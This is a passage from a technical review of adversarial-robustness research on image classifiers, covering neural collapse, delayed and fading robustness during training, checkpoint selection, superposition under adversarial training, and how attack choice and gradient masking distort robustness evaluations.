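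A large language model after one pass through its data is in some ways at an earlier stage of training than a small image classifier after 350 passes. The language model may be much stronger by every practical measure and still never enter the terminal phase. Results about fully collapsed classifiers therefore do not automatically become more relevant as models grow.

### New images and attacked images

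All four properties concern the training data, though Papyan and colleagues also checked the nearest-mean rule on test images, where it matched the network's answers more and more closely. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) looked for the first property on test images. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the training images collapsed to their class means, but the test images did not.

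Hui and colleagues argue that full collapse on new data is too much to expect. If every new image landed exactly on the mean of its correct class, the network's features would allow the best possible classification, even if it had been trained on only ten images. More training data led to tighter clusters of test images but looser clusters of training images. In some of their experiments, networks with more collapse on the training data also had features that worked less well on a different task. They conclude that collapse is mainly an optimisation phenomenon and that its connection to performance on new data is unclear.

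The link to robustness is also weaker than it first appeared. Papyan and colleagues took 100 test images per network and used the DeepFool attack to search for the smallest perturbation to each image that changed the network's answer. This perturbation grew during the terminal phase by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245, as a fraction of the image's length. The mean is about ten times the median, so a few networks must account for most of the gain.

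In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attacked fully collapsed networks. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet-18 for 400 epochs, three times each, and perturbed the training images with ten steps of PGD at 8/255. Random noise of similar size barely disturbed the simplex, but PGD moved each image's representation from its own class mean to close to that of another class, and accuracy fell to zero.

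This is informative about where the weakness lies. In a perfect simplex every pair of classes overlaps equally, so the class directions offer none of the uneven overlap that helped the attacker in the three-class example. The attack succeeded anyway, which means that these networks must be vulnerable in the layers before the class scores. Su and colleagues found some support for this by classifying attacked images by the nearest class mean in an early layer, which was right about 40% of the time. (The perturbations were designed to fool the whole network, though, so an attack aimed at this simpler classifier might do better.)

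Adversarially trained networks can also collapse. Su and colleagues trained networks until they classified every perturbed training image correctly, and found that the clean and perturbed images formed the same simplex, with the perturbed ones more scattered around the corners. But the simplex is not necessary for robustness. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that balances clean and robust accuracy, also produces robust networks, but with TRADES no simplex formed and the spread within classes was about ten times larger.

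Later work found a case where collapse does harm. In *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension*, Andriopoulos, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied regression, where a network predicts continuous quantities such as the forces at a robot's joints. In regression, collapse means that the representations use only as many linear directions as there are outputs. On five simulated robots, collapsed networks had higher test error than uncollapsed ones. For one robot, the six target outputs varied along roughly 5.3 dimensions, but a collapsed network's representations varied along only 3.6, too few to reproduce the targets. A modest amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights, was often enough to cause collapse.

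Andriopoulos and colleagues also cite a 2025 proof by Súkeník and colleagues that neural collapse gives the lowest possible training loss for regularised ResNets and transformers. This makes it plausible that large classifiers will approach collapse, but it doesn't guarantee that a given training run will reach it.

### Robustness that arrives late

Grokking is a sharp improvement on new data long after a network has fitted its training data. Researchers first described it in small transformers that learned modular arithmetic. In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) report a similar delay for robustness. They trained networks without adversarial examples and attacked the test images with PGD throughout the run.

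In the study's main example, a narrow ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy began to rise after about 10,000 training steps and was almost level with clean accuracy by 200,000. The smallest attack budget in the study was 0.03, just under 8/255. A small network trained on only 1,000 MNIST digits, in batches of 200, also began to gain robustness after about 10,000 steps. At five steps per epoch, that is 2,000 epochs, far more than the 350 in most of the neural collapse experiments.

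Measured robustness can rise because the attack fails, even if the network is no more robust. PGD follows the gradient of the loss, which can become so small in an extremely confident network that the attack stops making progress. Humayun and colleagues therefore also used AutoAttack, the battery of four attacks behind the RobustBench ranking. Robustness rose against it as well, which makes a failure of PGD a less likely explanation.

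The researchers' explanation is geometric. Many networks divide the space of possible inputs into regions and apply a single linear function within each. The researchers estimated how densely the region boundaries were packed around an image by counting the neurons that switched on or off within a small neighbourhood. The count typically fell, then rose while the network was fitting the training data, then fell again. During the second fall, the boundaries moved away from the images and gathered near the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes. In one MNIST network, two patches near the decision boundary contained about 88,000 and 123,000 regions, compared with 32,000 to 33,000 in patches of the same size further away. With fewer boundaries around each image, the network behaves more smoothly there, so a small perturbation has less effect.

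The second fall always came before the gain in robustness. Humayun and colleagues say they do not know why the fall happens so late. Wider networks and more training data made it happen earlier. Training on randomly labelled images, which a network can only memorise, delayed it.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer by the average and spread of the current batch, had the largest effect. When the researchers added it to their CIFAR-10 networks, delayed robustness disappeared or came much later. In a ResNet-18 with batch normalisation trained on the full ImageNet dataset, the boundaries showed no sign of moving away from the images. Most strong convolutional networks use batch normalisation, so this is a serious obstacle to applying the finding to them. It probably also explains why Su and colleagues could reduce an ordinary ResNet-18 to zero accuracy after 400 epochs,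 since the standard design includes batch normalisation. Many transformers use a different kind of normalisation, and Humayun and colleagues did observe delayed robustness to perturbations of the internal token vectors in a 12-layer language model.

Later work builds on the idea but does not settle how general it is. *GrokAlign* (2025) reports that limiting the size of a network's Jacobian, which measures how much each output changes with each input, can induce grokking and robustness. If so, a suitable penalty can produce the same change without the long wait.

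The timing can also vary widely by chance. *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026) measured delayed accuracy, not robustness, in networks trained from five seeds per setting. Four of the five two-layer networks grokked between 20,000 and 210,000 steps after fitting their training data, and the fifth had not by 400,000. None of the four-layer networks grokked within that limit. Three of the five eight-layer networks did, with the help of shortcut connections and normalisation. If delayed robustness is equally erratic, its absence from one run is weak evidence that longer training would not help.

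### Robustness that fades

Longer adversarial training can make a network less robust. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured robust accuracy on the test images throughout training. It peaked shortly after epoch 100, when the schedule first reduced the learning rate, and then declined, even as the loss on perturbed training images kept falling. They call this robust overfitting and found it on four datasets.

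| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy during training | Robust accuracy at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Smoother learning-rate schedules produced smoother curves, but robustness still declined. It also declined in wider networks, though they were more robust overall. Stopping early worked better than any of the standard remedies for overfitting that were tested, each used alone until the end of training. These included weight penalties, blanking out parts of the images, and blending pairs of images.

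When Rice and colleagues added 500,000 images labelled by another network, robust accuracy no longer declined severely late in training, although it fluctuated widely from epoch to epoch. The best checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) reached 59.8%, compared with 53.1% for the same type of network with early stopping alone. Robust overfitting may therefore be milder in stronger networks trained on much larger datasets.

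Shi, Liu and Cao (2024), in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?*, treat robust overfitting as an established observation and prove that it is avoidable in principle. If the classes are well separated and the perturbations are not too large, some sufficiently large networks fit the perturbed training data almost perfectly and still do well on new data under attack. The proof constructs these networks but does not show that ordinary training would find them.

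### Why both results can be right

Humayun and colleagues found that robustness rose late in training, and Rice and colleagues found that it fell. The most important difference is that the first group trained networks on ordinary images and the second on adversarially perturbed ones. In ordinary training, the network never sees a perturbed image, so it cannot memorise any. Its robust accuracy starts near zero, and anything that smooths the network around its data can only raise it. In adversarial training, the network has already learned a good deal of robustness by epoch 100. After that, it can lower its loss further by fitting the perturbations of individual training images, but this does not carry over to new images.

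Rice and colleagues' networks also had batch normalisation, which removed or postponed the late gain in the other study. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could train one network design for equally long with ordinary and adversarial training, each with and without batch normalisation.

Neither result supports a general rule that longer training increases or decreases robustness. Whether robustness rises or falls depends at least on the training objective, and probably on the architecture and the amount of data.

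Robust overfitting also affects how we should interpret the geometry of adversarially trained networks. Su and colleagues found a shared simplex after 400 epochs of adversarial training, using the same budget as Rice and colleagues and a similar schedule. Robust test accuracy had probably peaked long before then. They also report that collapse fails on test images even more clearly after adversarial training than after ordinary training. The simplex may therefore belong to an overfitted network, and the more robust network from around epoch 100 may have a quite different geometry.

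### What a single checkpoint can show

One checkpoint is enough to show that something is possible. If an attack succeeds on it, that network is vulnerable, and if its class means form a simplex, training can produce that geometry. A researcher can also measure the checkpoint's accuracy and geometry as precisely as the test data allow.

But we cannot tell from one checkpoint which way a network is changing. A CIFAR-10 network with 50% robust accuracy after adversarial training may be rising to 57% or falling from it. Comparing two networks at the same epoch does not solve the problem, because one may have reached the terminal phase long before the other. Matching them on test accuracy is also unreliable, because the DenseNet gained only 0.05 points while its geometry was still changing.

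The choice of checkpoint can even create an apparent difference between two methods. The TRADES paper reported 56.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which looked like a substantial improvement on plain adversarial training. Rice and colleagues got 57.7% from the best checkpoint of a plain adversarial training run, using the same architecture and attack. When they ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell to 49.4%. Much of TRADES's apparent advantage came from comparing its early checkpoint with a late checkpoint of plain adversarial training.

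Picking the checkpoint with the best test score makes a network look slightly better than it is, because that score is partly due to chance. Rice and colleagues avoided this by setting aside 1,000 training images and stopping when robust accuracy on those was highest. The checkpoint they chose had 53.1% robust accuracy on the test set, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint that scored best on the test set. Researchers should also choose the checkpoint by the quantity they are studying. Two of the three ImageNet networks of Papyan and colleagues lost clean accuracy during the terminal phase, so a researcher who kept the most accurate checkpoint could miss much of the collapse. The choice also matters under natural distribution shift, since effective robustness can change during fine-tuning.

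For a large pretrained network, only the final weights may be available, but training can sometimes be continued from them. Rice and colleagues continued training published ImageNet networks that had been adversarially trained, and robust accuracy against perturbations of limited overall length dropped from 37.0% to 5.2%.

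## Can a larger network reverse a finding?

A larger network may reverse an effect found in a smaller one. The clearest candidate is the claim that adversarial training reduces superposition. Toy networks and indirect evidence from a full-sized image classifier support this claim. However, *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) reports that adversarial training lowered the estimated number of features in narrow networks and raised it in wide ones.

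### Less crowding in toy networks

Gorton and Lewis (2025) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial vulnerability and may be the main one. If attackers exploit interference between overlapping features, a network trained to resist them should learn features that overlap less.

Gorton and Lewis tested this in the standard toy model of superposition. The network compresses 100 input features x into 20 hidden values h and then tries to reconstruct all 100:

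h = Wx,  x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Here W is a table of weights, b is a list of adjustable offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each feature has its own column of W, whose length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it doesn't. The sum of the squared weights is therefore roughly the number of features represented, and dividing it by 20, the number of dimensions, gives the number of features per dimension. If that number is above 1, the network must be using superposition.

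The researchers first changed the amount of superposition and measured robustness. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was present 10% to 100% of the time. As Elhage and colleagues had found, rarer features led to more superposition, and an attack of fixed relative size (10% of the average input's length) did more damage. The one exception was that vulnerability dipped when features settled into opposite pairs. Models trained on rarer features were also tested on sparser inputs. Gorton and Lewis argue that sparser inputs should make a model look safer, so the true effect is probably larger than measured.

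They then trained new models on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs to see how changing robustness affected superposition. With the data held the same, these models represented fewer features per dimension. In one pair they examined closely, the average overlap between features was about half as large in the robust model. The robust models were often harder to attack than their superposition would predict, so the number of features per dimension doesn't fully explain their robustness.

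### Which features disappear

*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) repeated the experiment with the same toy model and found the same reduction. Elimadi also counted the features each network dropped, meaning those whose column was shorter than 0.01. Adversarially trained models dropped more at all four levels of sparsity tested, where each feature was absent between 78% and 90% of the time, a range he chose because the effect appears there. When features were absent 70% of the time or less, both kinds of model dropped most of them, and at 98% or more both kept them all. Even in the toy model, then, the finding holds only at some levels of sparsity.

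To learn which features disappear, Elimadi multiplied 30 of the 100 features in the data by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2. The adversarially trained model dropped exactly the 70 weak features at every sparsity level, while the ordinary model dropped none at the two highest levels. He argues that an attack can easily overwrite weak features, which raises the training loss, so the network does better without them. With fewer features to store, it needs less superposition.

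The planted contrast between strong and weak features was extreme, however. When features are absent 90% of the time, a typical input contains about three strong features with values between 5.4 and 6, so its length is around 10. The attacker's budget is a tenth of that, or about 1, which is five times the largest value a weak feature can take. An attack can therefore mask the weak features completely, and a network could hardly treat them any differently. Real features presumably cover a range of strengths. Elimadi acknowledges that the findings are limited to toy models and names real networks as the next step.

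His explanation also covers only the loss of features. A network with spare capacity might drop fragile features and still add others that help it resist attacks.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true features of a real image classifier, so Gorton and Lewis measured reconstruction error as a substitute for counting them. They trained sparse autoencoders on the activations of four published ImageNet ResNet-18 networks, one ordinary and three adversarially trained at increasing strengths. Each autoencoder had to rebuild a network's activations from only 8, 16 or 32 active features at a time. The more robust the network, the smaller the reconstruction error.

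Gorton and Lewis interpret the lower error as a sign of less superposition. A crowded layer has more features for the autoencoder to learn, more of them are likely to be active at once, and their directions are easier to confuse. They had no hypothesis for what else could lower the error. But a robust network might ignore fine detail, so that its activations vary mainly along a few directions. An autoencoder could then reconstruct them well even if the features overlapped as much as before. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also cautions that untested confounds limit what a measure based on recovering features can establish about how many features there are or how much they interfere.

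The observation has since gained some support. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) compares autoencoders of equal size and sparsity on a robust and a standard model. The error was 1.129 for the robust model and 1.160 for the standard one, or 2.65% lower for the robust model. Three autoencoder seeds gave almost the same result, so the measurement is reliable for these two models, but varying the seed does not measure how much separately trained networks would differ.

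Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network more robust. The evidence from real networks therefore covers only the effect of robustness on superposition.

### Counting effective features

Bereska and colleagues also use sparse autoencoders, but they measure how the network spreads its activity over the features rather than how well the autoencoder reconstructs that activity. For a layer with N neurons, the calculation has four steps.

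1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations, with a penalty on the total activation of its features.
2. Add up each feature's activation over a large sample of inputs, and divide by the total for all features. The result is the feature's share, pᵢ.
3. Compute the entropy of the shares, H(p) = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, and from it the number of effective features, F = exp(H(p)).
4. Divide by the number of neurons. The ratio F/N is the measure of superposition.

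Entropy is highest when all shares are equal, and F then equals the number of features. If a layer has two neurons and the autoencoder finds four features with shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.367 + 0.361 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 1.280, so F = e^1.280, or about 3.6, and F/N is 1.8. With shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, the layer would still have four features, but F would be only about 2.6.

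The researchers interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference. An F/N above 1 then means the layer is compressing more than it can without loss. They checked the method on 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into five neurons. The values from the autoencoders correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the models' weights.

### From eight units to 512

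Bereska and colleagues applied the measure to three kinds of network: multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before; small convolutional networks (CNNs); and ResNet-18. They trained the MLPs and small CNNs on two to ten classes from MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, a harder dataset of clothing images in the same format, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. They trained each network normally and then adversarially with PGD at several budgets. For each type of network, they fitted a straight line to the number of effective features against the budget, then divided the slope by the number of effective features without adversarial training. A positive slope means that adversarial training adds features.

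In MLPs with a single hidden layer trained on MNIST, adversarial training reduced the number of features at 8 units, regardless of the number of classes, but increased it at 512 units, even with all ten classes. CNNs followed the same pattern, with a decrease at 8 filters and an increase at 64. In the MLPs, the effect switched from a decrease to an increase somewhere between 32 and 128 units, so a researcher who had tested only the two smallest sizes would have concluded that adversarial training always reduces the number of features.

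The smallest networks may have lost features because adversarial training stopped them from working. Mądry and colleagues' tiny digit classifier gave the same answer for every image after training against PGD. A network that fails in this way needs few features, so its feature count would fall without any reorganisation for robustness. Bereska and colleagues give no accuracies for their adversarially trained networks in the text, so it is unclear whether the 8-unit networks learned to resist attacks or stopped working. This kind of failure would not explain the gains in features at 512 units.

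The researchers varied ResNet-18's width from a quarter of the standard size to double. The slope rose by about 65 over that range, or 31.0 for each unit of the natural logarithm of width. Adversarial training hardly changed the number of features at a quarter of the standard width, but at double width the slope approached 80. If growth is linear, that means about 3.5 times as many effective features at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255.

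This trend rests on only four network widths, which leaves two degrees of freedom after fitting a straight line. The reported result is t = 15.7 (p = 0.004), with the line explaining 92.9% of the variation. In an ordinary fit to four points, 92.9% would correspond to a t of only about 5.1 and a p of about 0.04. The reported fit gave more weight to the more precise measurements, which may explain the difference. Either way, the slope very probably rises with width over this range. But four points from one design on one dataset can't show whether the rise continues, levels off or reverses in much wider networks.

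### Two directions in one network

The average also combines opposite changes within ResNet-18. Adversarial training reduced effective features by up to 50% in the early layers, left the middle layers about the same, and increased them up to fourfold in the deep layers. In the narrowest version, the early layers still lost some features, but the deep layers no longer gained any. Bereska and colleagues suggest this may be because small perturbations easily exploit the low-level image statistics in early layers, so the network has to reduce features there, whereas it can safely add more abstract features in deep layers.

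The single figure for each network is an average that gives more weight to layers with more parameters. About three quarters of the parameters in a standard ResNet-18 are in its last stage, so the steep positive slope mostly describes the deep layers. Weighting every layer equally would give a lower average, which might have a different sign at some widths. Anyone applying the result to a stronger network therefore needs to know which layers matter for their purpose. An engineer who monitors early layers for signs of an attack might find fewer features there after adversarial training, even if the network gained features overall.

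### Harder tasks push the other way

Adding classes had the opposite effect to adding width. Adversarial training increased the number of features by up to 100% with two classes but cut it by up to 60% with ten, with the largest cuts in early layers. Fashion-MNIST gave lower slopes than MNIST with the same number of classes (p = 0.047), so image difficulty also appears to matter.

Bereska and colleagues therefore attribute whether adversarial training adds or removes features to the ratio of the task's demands to the network's capacity. When the network has capacity to spare, which they call the abundance regime, adversarial training adds features that help with defence. In the scarcity regime, the task already strains the network's capacity, and adversarial training removes features.

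A larger network may stay in the same regime if its task is also harder. Doubling a network's width while moving it from ten classes to 1,000, for example, could leave it more crowded than before. Size alone therefore does not predict whether a finding will reverse. Stronger networks are often both larger and trained on harder tasks, and these two differences may have opposite effects.

The ratio fits the results of Gorton and Lewis too. Their toy model had to fit 100 features into 20 dimensions, which is scarcity by design. Their ResNet-18 networks had to distinguish the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, whereas the ResNet-18 networks that gained features had only the ten of CIFAR-10. The same design could well have spare capacity on one dataset and none on the other. (The capacity of the ImageNet networks is somewhat uncertain, because Gorton and Lewis list layers up to 2,048 values wide, although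 the last representation of ResNet-18 normally has 512.)

However, no one can yet calculate the ratio in advance. Bereska and colleagues ranked tasks by their number of classes, which does not account for the difference between digits and clothes. Width and number of filters are also only rough measures of capacity. Researchers can therefore use the ratio to explain a sign they have already measured, but not to predict where a particular ImageNet classifier will fall.

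Some results also fit this pattern poorly. With three classes, weak adversarial training added features and strong adversarial training removed them, so the direction of the effect depended on the attack budget as well as on network size and task difficulty. Some MLPs had fewer features with two classes than with three. The statistical evidence was weaker for MLPs (p of about 0.09) than for CNNs (p below 0.02), and the researchers do not know why.

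### Do the two groups measure the same thing?

Adversarial training can both lower reconstruction error and raise the number of effective features, F. The error depends heavily on how many features are active at once, while F depends on how many the network uses over the whole dataset. Suppose that an ordinary network has 50 features, all used equally, and that each image activates ten of them. After adversarial training it has 100 features, and each image activates only three. An autoencoder limited to eight active features has to leave out two for every image in the ordinary network, but it can represent every image fully in the robust one. The error falls, which Gorton and Lewis would read as less superposition, but F doubles from 50 to 100, which Bereska and colleagues would read as more.

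F also doesn't measure the angles between features. The two three-class models that Stevinson and colleagues compared and the dip that Gorton and Lewis saw for opposite pairs suggest that the arrangement of features matters to an attacker. If adversarial training rearranged the same features so that they interfered less, F would not change. F could also fall without interference falling. Four features need at least four neurons to avoid interference, because four directions can't all be at right angles in three dimensions. Yet in the example with shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, F is 2.6, which implies that three neurons are enough. Bereska and colleagues describe F as a proxy for the complexity of a representation, better suited to comparing networks than to counting features.

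The results on adversarial training are ratios to the ordinary network, so they do not show whether the wide layers ended up with more features than neurons. A layer with 512 neurons that goes from 100 effective features to 200 has doubled its count, but it still has no superposition by the researchers' definition, because its ratio of features to neurons (F/N) is below 1. If the wide layers gained features but still have fewer features than neurons, the results would contradict the simpler rule that robust networks have fewer features, but not the idea that they avoid interference.

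The fixed penalty in the autoencoder could also create a difference by itself. Training it minimises

‖x − x′‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

where x is the layer's activations, x′ the reconstruction, zᵢ the activation of feature i, and λ the strength of the penalty, which was 0.1 in all the adversarial experiments. If adversarial training doubled the size of all activations, the first term would grow fourfold but the second only twofold. The penalty would then have half as much influence, and the autoencoder could use more features although the network's features were the same. In a test on an artificial task, the count levelled off as the dictionary grew when λ was 0.1, but kept growing when λ was 0.01. Gorton and Lewis rescaled each network's activations before training their autoencoders. The settings that Bereska and colleagues list do not include such a step, so a change in scale could explain part of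 their result. It would have to depend on width and difficulty in just the right way to explain the whole pattern, which seems less likely.

The evidence therefore supports the reversal reasonably well for effective features, but much less well for interference. It would help to apply both measures to the same networks, starting with the wide ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, where effective features increased most. If the reconstruction error also fell there, the two groups would have measured different properties of the same change.

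### Width and crowding varied separately

Stevinson and colleagues used toy networks with known classes, which avoids the difficulty of finding features. They varied the number of dimensions, m, and the number of classes per dimension, k/m, and measured robust accuracy under an attack of fixed strength. This helps separate the effect of a network's size from that of crowding. The experiment covers ordinary training, so it cannot show whether adversarial training adds or removes features.

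| Classes per dimension | Robust accuracy, 2 dimensions | Robust accuracy, 5 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.7% (2 classes) | 92.0% (5 classes) |
| 2 | 75.8% (4 classes) | 87.2% (10 classes) |
| 3 | 31.0% (6 classes) | 59.0% (15 classes) |
| 4 | 11.1% (8 classes) | 33.5% (20 classes) |

At either width, robust accuracy falls steeply as the classes become more crowded. With two or more classes per dimension, the wider network is more robust at the same level of crowding. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that crowding drives vulnerability and that extra capacity gives some additional protection at matched crowding. The second conclusion does not hold in the first row, where the wider network does worse. Both networks in that row have enough dimensions to place every class at a right angle to the others, so interference is an unlikely cause. The wider network has five classes instead of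 two, so its highest-scoring classes may more often have similar scores.

The table doesn't fully isolate crowding, because going down a column also adds classes, and a network with more classes has more possible wrong answers. Crowding still has a clear effect. Robust accuracy is 11.1% with eight classes in two dimensions and 87.2% with ten classes in five dimensions. It drops to 33.5% when the five-dimensional network has to handle 20 classes, which restores the original crowding. So most of the benefit of the extra dimensions disappears when the task grows with the network.

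### Whether large networks stay crowded

Stevinson and colleagues conjecture that their mechanism remains relevant in large models. A larger model has more dimensions, but a task such as predicting internet text involves many rare but useful concepts, and the model can use the extra dimensions to represent more of them. Even in Llama 3 8B, a language model with about 8 billion parameters, the output layer has to score more than 128,000 tokens from a representation of 4,096 numbers, or about 31 tokens per dimension.

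The evidence offered for the conjecture is earlier work that found superposition in frontier language models and the observation that larger models need larger sparse-autoencoder dictionaries. The dictionary evidence is suggestive, but researchers choose the size of the dictionary, and a larger one may split a single feature into several. Even if larger models do have more features, those features may not be more crowded, because the number of dimensions grows too.

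The researchers' own experiment shows that a wide layer may not use all its dimensions. They trained vision transformers on CIFAR-10 without a bottleneck, so the last representation had 384 dimensions for only ten classes. As they increased weight decay, the number of directions needed to account for 95% of the variation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation between the predicted and actual attack profiles rose from 0.14 to 0.79. A large network can therefore still confine its features to a few dimensions. This makes the ratio of task demands to capacity harder to estimate, since neither the number of neurons nor the width multiplier measures how many dimensions a trained network actually uses.

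This evidence makes it plausible that large models remain crowded. It gives weaker support to the idea that attacks on them work mainly through interference, a question Stevinson and colleagues leave to future work. If demand does keep pace with capacity, the ratio account implies that adversarial training would remove features from a large language model, as it does in the toy networks. Bereska and colleagues also consider the possibility that very large models are not limited by capacity at all, in which case adversarial training should add features. The largest network they tested was a ResNet-18 at double width, and they list vision transformers and language models with billions of parameters among the tests still to be done.

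## Can the training recipe or the attack produce the finding?

Researchers may compare networks that were attacked at different strengths or trained with different settings. Either difference can produce a gap that looks like an effect of architecture or geometry. Ismalej and colleagues report that the same defences can rank in opposite orders on accuracy under attack and on representational geometry, but their own measurements suggest that most of this conflict comes from the choice of attack.

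### Forty-eight digit classifiers

Each of the 48 networks was trained on only 1,000 of the 60,000 MNIST training images. Three were trained normally and the other 45 adversarially, with three seeds for each combination of three attacks and five budgets. Average clean accuracy ranged from 86% to 92%, depending on the training, while good networks exceed 99% on MNIST.

All three attacks take a single step, based on the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels. They differ only in how they scale g to the budget ε:

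- sign attack: δ = ε · sign(g)
- length-scaled attack: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖₂
- peak-scaled attack: δ = ε · g / ‖g‖∞

Here ‖g‖₂ is the length of the gradient and ‖g‖∞ its largest entry. (The researchers call the attacks FGSM, ℓ2 and ℓ∞.)

To measure geometry, they took the 64 numbers computed just before the class scores for 1,000 test images, clean and attacked, and mapped them together into three dimensions. Displacement is the average distance between an image's clean and attacked positions, divided by the median distance between two clean images. Neighbour recovery is the share of attacked images whose clean version is among the ten nearest clean images.

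When networks faced the attack they were trained on at its largest budget (32/255 for the sign and peak-scaled attacks), accuracy fell by 17.3 percentage points with peak-scaled training, 32.6 with sign training and 39.8 with length-scaled training. Peak-scaled training was the best defence by this standard test. But averaged over all three attacks, it had the largest displacement (0.233) and the lowest neighbour recovery (30%) of the three defences.

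### Why equal ε did not mean equal difficulty

The tests were unequal. At 8/255, the undefended networks lost 23.2 points under the sign attack but only 5.5 under the peak-scaled attack.

The formulas explain most of the difference. The sign attack moves every pixel with a non-zero gradient by the full ε, while the peak-scaled attack moves only the pixel with the largest gradient that far. Suppose that one pixel has a gradient of 1 and 100 others have a gradient of 0.1. The sign attack raises the loss by about (1 + 100 × 0.1)ε = 11ε. The peak-scaled attack moves the 100 weaker pixels by only 0.1ε each, so it raises the loss by about (1 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.1)ε = 2ε. In the experiment, with the same per-pixel limit of 8/255 for both attacks, the average length of the perturbation was 0.67 for the sign attack and 0.16 for the peak-scaled one.

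The order of the attacks reverses when they are matched by length. At 32/255, the peak-scaled perturbations had an average length of 0.64, close to that of the sign attack at 8/255, and the undefended networks lost 38.0 points instead of 23.2. A perturbation along the gradient is the most effective for a given length, and the sign attack is the most effective for a given limit per pixel. Any claim that two attacks are equally strong therefore needs to state whether they were matched by length or by the limit per pixel.

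The unequal tests also explain why accuracy and geometry conflict. The researchers measured accuracy under each network's own attack but averaged displacement over all three attacks. The two measures agree when they use the same attack. The table compares two of the defences at the largest budget.

| Training attack | Points lost, own attack | Displacement, own attack | Points lost, sign attack | Displacement, sign attack |
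|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | 32.6 | 0.206 | 32.6 | 0.206 |
| Peak-scaled | 17.3 | 0.133 | 72.1 | 0.300 |

The peak-scaled defence looks better by both measures under its own attack but worse by both under the sign attack. At budgets of 8/255 and above, it lost more accuracy than the other two defences under every shared attack, probably because it trained on much smaller perturbations and so learned less robustness. If so, its large displacement is a sign of a weak defence rather than a strong one with unusual geometry.

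Ismalej and colleagues themselves attribute the disagreement to the choice of evaluation attack. They acknowledge that the same ε made some tests harder than others, and suggest matching the size of the applied perturbations in future work. They also note that their results come from small networks on MNIST with single-step attacks.

The broader point, that accuracy and geometry measure different things, still has some support. At the largest budget, peak-scaled training reduced the accuracy lost to the sign attack by 16% and the displacement by 28%, compared with no defence. But the mapping into three dimensions also affects measures of geometry. Under the sign attack at 16/255, neighbour recovery for the undefended networks was 25% in the three-dimensional map but 87% in the original 64 dimensions.

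### How an attack can fail unnoticed

Multi-step attacks such as PGD are stronger, but they can stall on a very confident network and make it look robust when it isn't. The formula for the gradient shows why. If p_y is the probability the network gives the correct class and zᵢ is the score of class i, the gradient of the usual loss is

−(1 − p_y)∇z_y + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ, summed over the wrong classes i

When the network is almost certain of the correct class, 1 − p_y and every wrong-class pᵢ are close to zero, so the whole gradient is too. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can cause this. Suppose a two-class network gives scores of 5 and 0, so the wrong class has a probability of about 0.7%. If we multiply both scores by 100, the network's answer stays the same for every image, but the probability of the wrong class drops to about 10⁻²¹⁷, which rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. The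 gradient is then exactly zero and PGD has no direction to follow, even though the adversarial examples haven't changed.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence, which made PGD ineffective. Dividing the defence's scores by a constant was alone enough to give a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

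Random noise inside a network, or operations with no usable gradient, can also keep an attack from finding the network's weaknesses. Researchers call this gradient masking or obfuscated gradients. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examines nine defences from one machine-learning conference and concludes that seven relied on this effect.

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to make such failures less likely without tuning for each defence. Two of its four attacks are improved versions of PGD. They start with large steps and halve the step size when progress stalls, then continue from the best point found so far. One of them also replaces the usual loss with

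−(z_y − highest wrong score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change this fraction, because it scales the top and bottom equally. The version in AutoAttack targets particular wrong classes and uses a slightly different denominator. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so it can succeed where the other attacks have no usable gradient.

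Changing the loss mattered more than changing the step size. Over 43 defended networks, the best ordinary version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.8%. Automatic step sizes lowered this to 54.0%, and the new loss lowered it to 48.5%. Croce and Hein ran the full AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, they obtained lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported, and for 13 networks the reduction was more than 10%.

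They recommend AutoAttack as a minimal test and do not claim that it finds every weakness. Checking for common warning signs of obfuscated gradients is not conclusive either. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) point out that researchers had begun to treat a list of five such signs as a conclusive test, although it does not cover every case.

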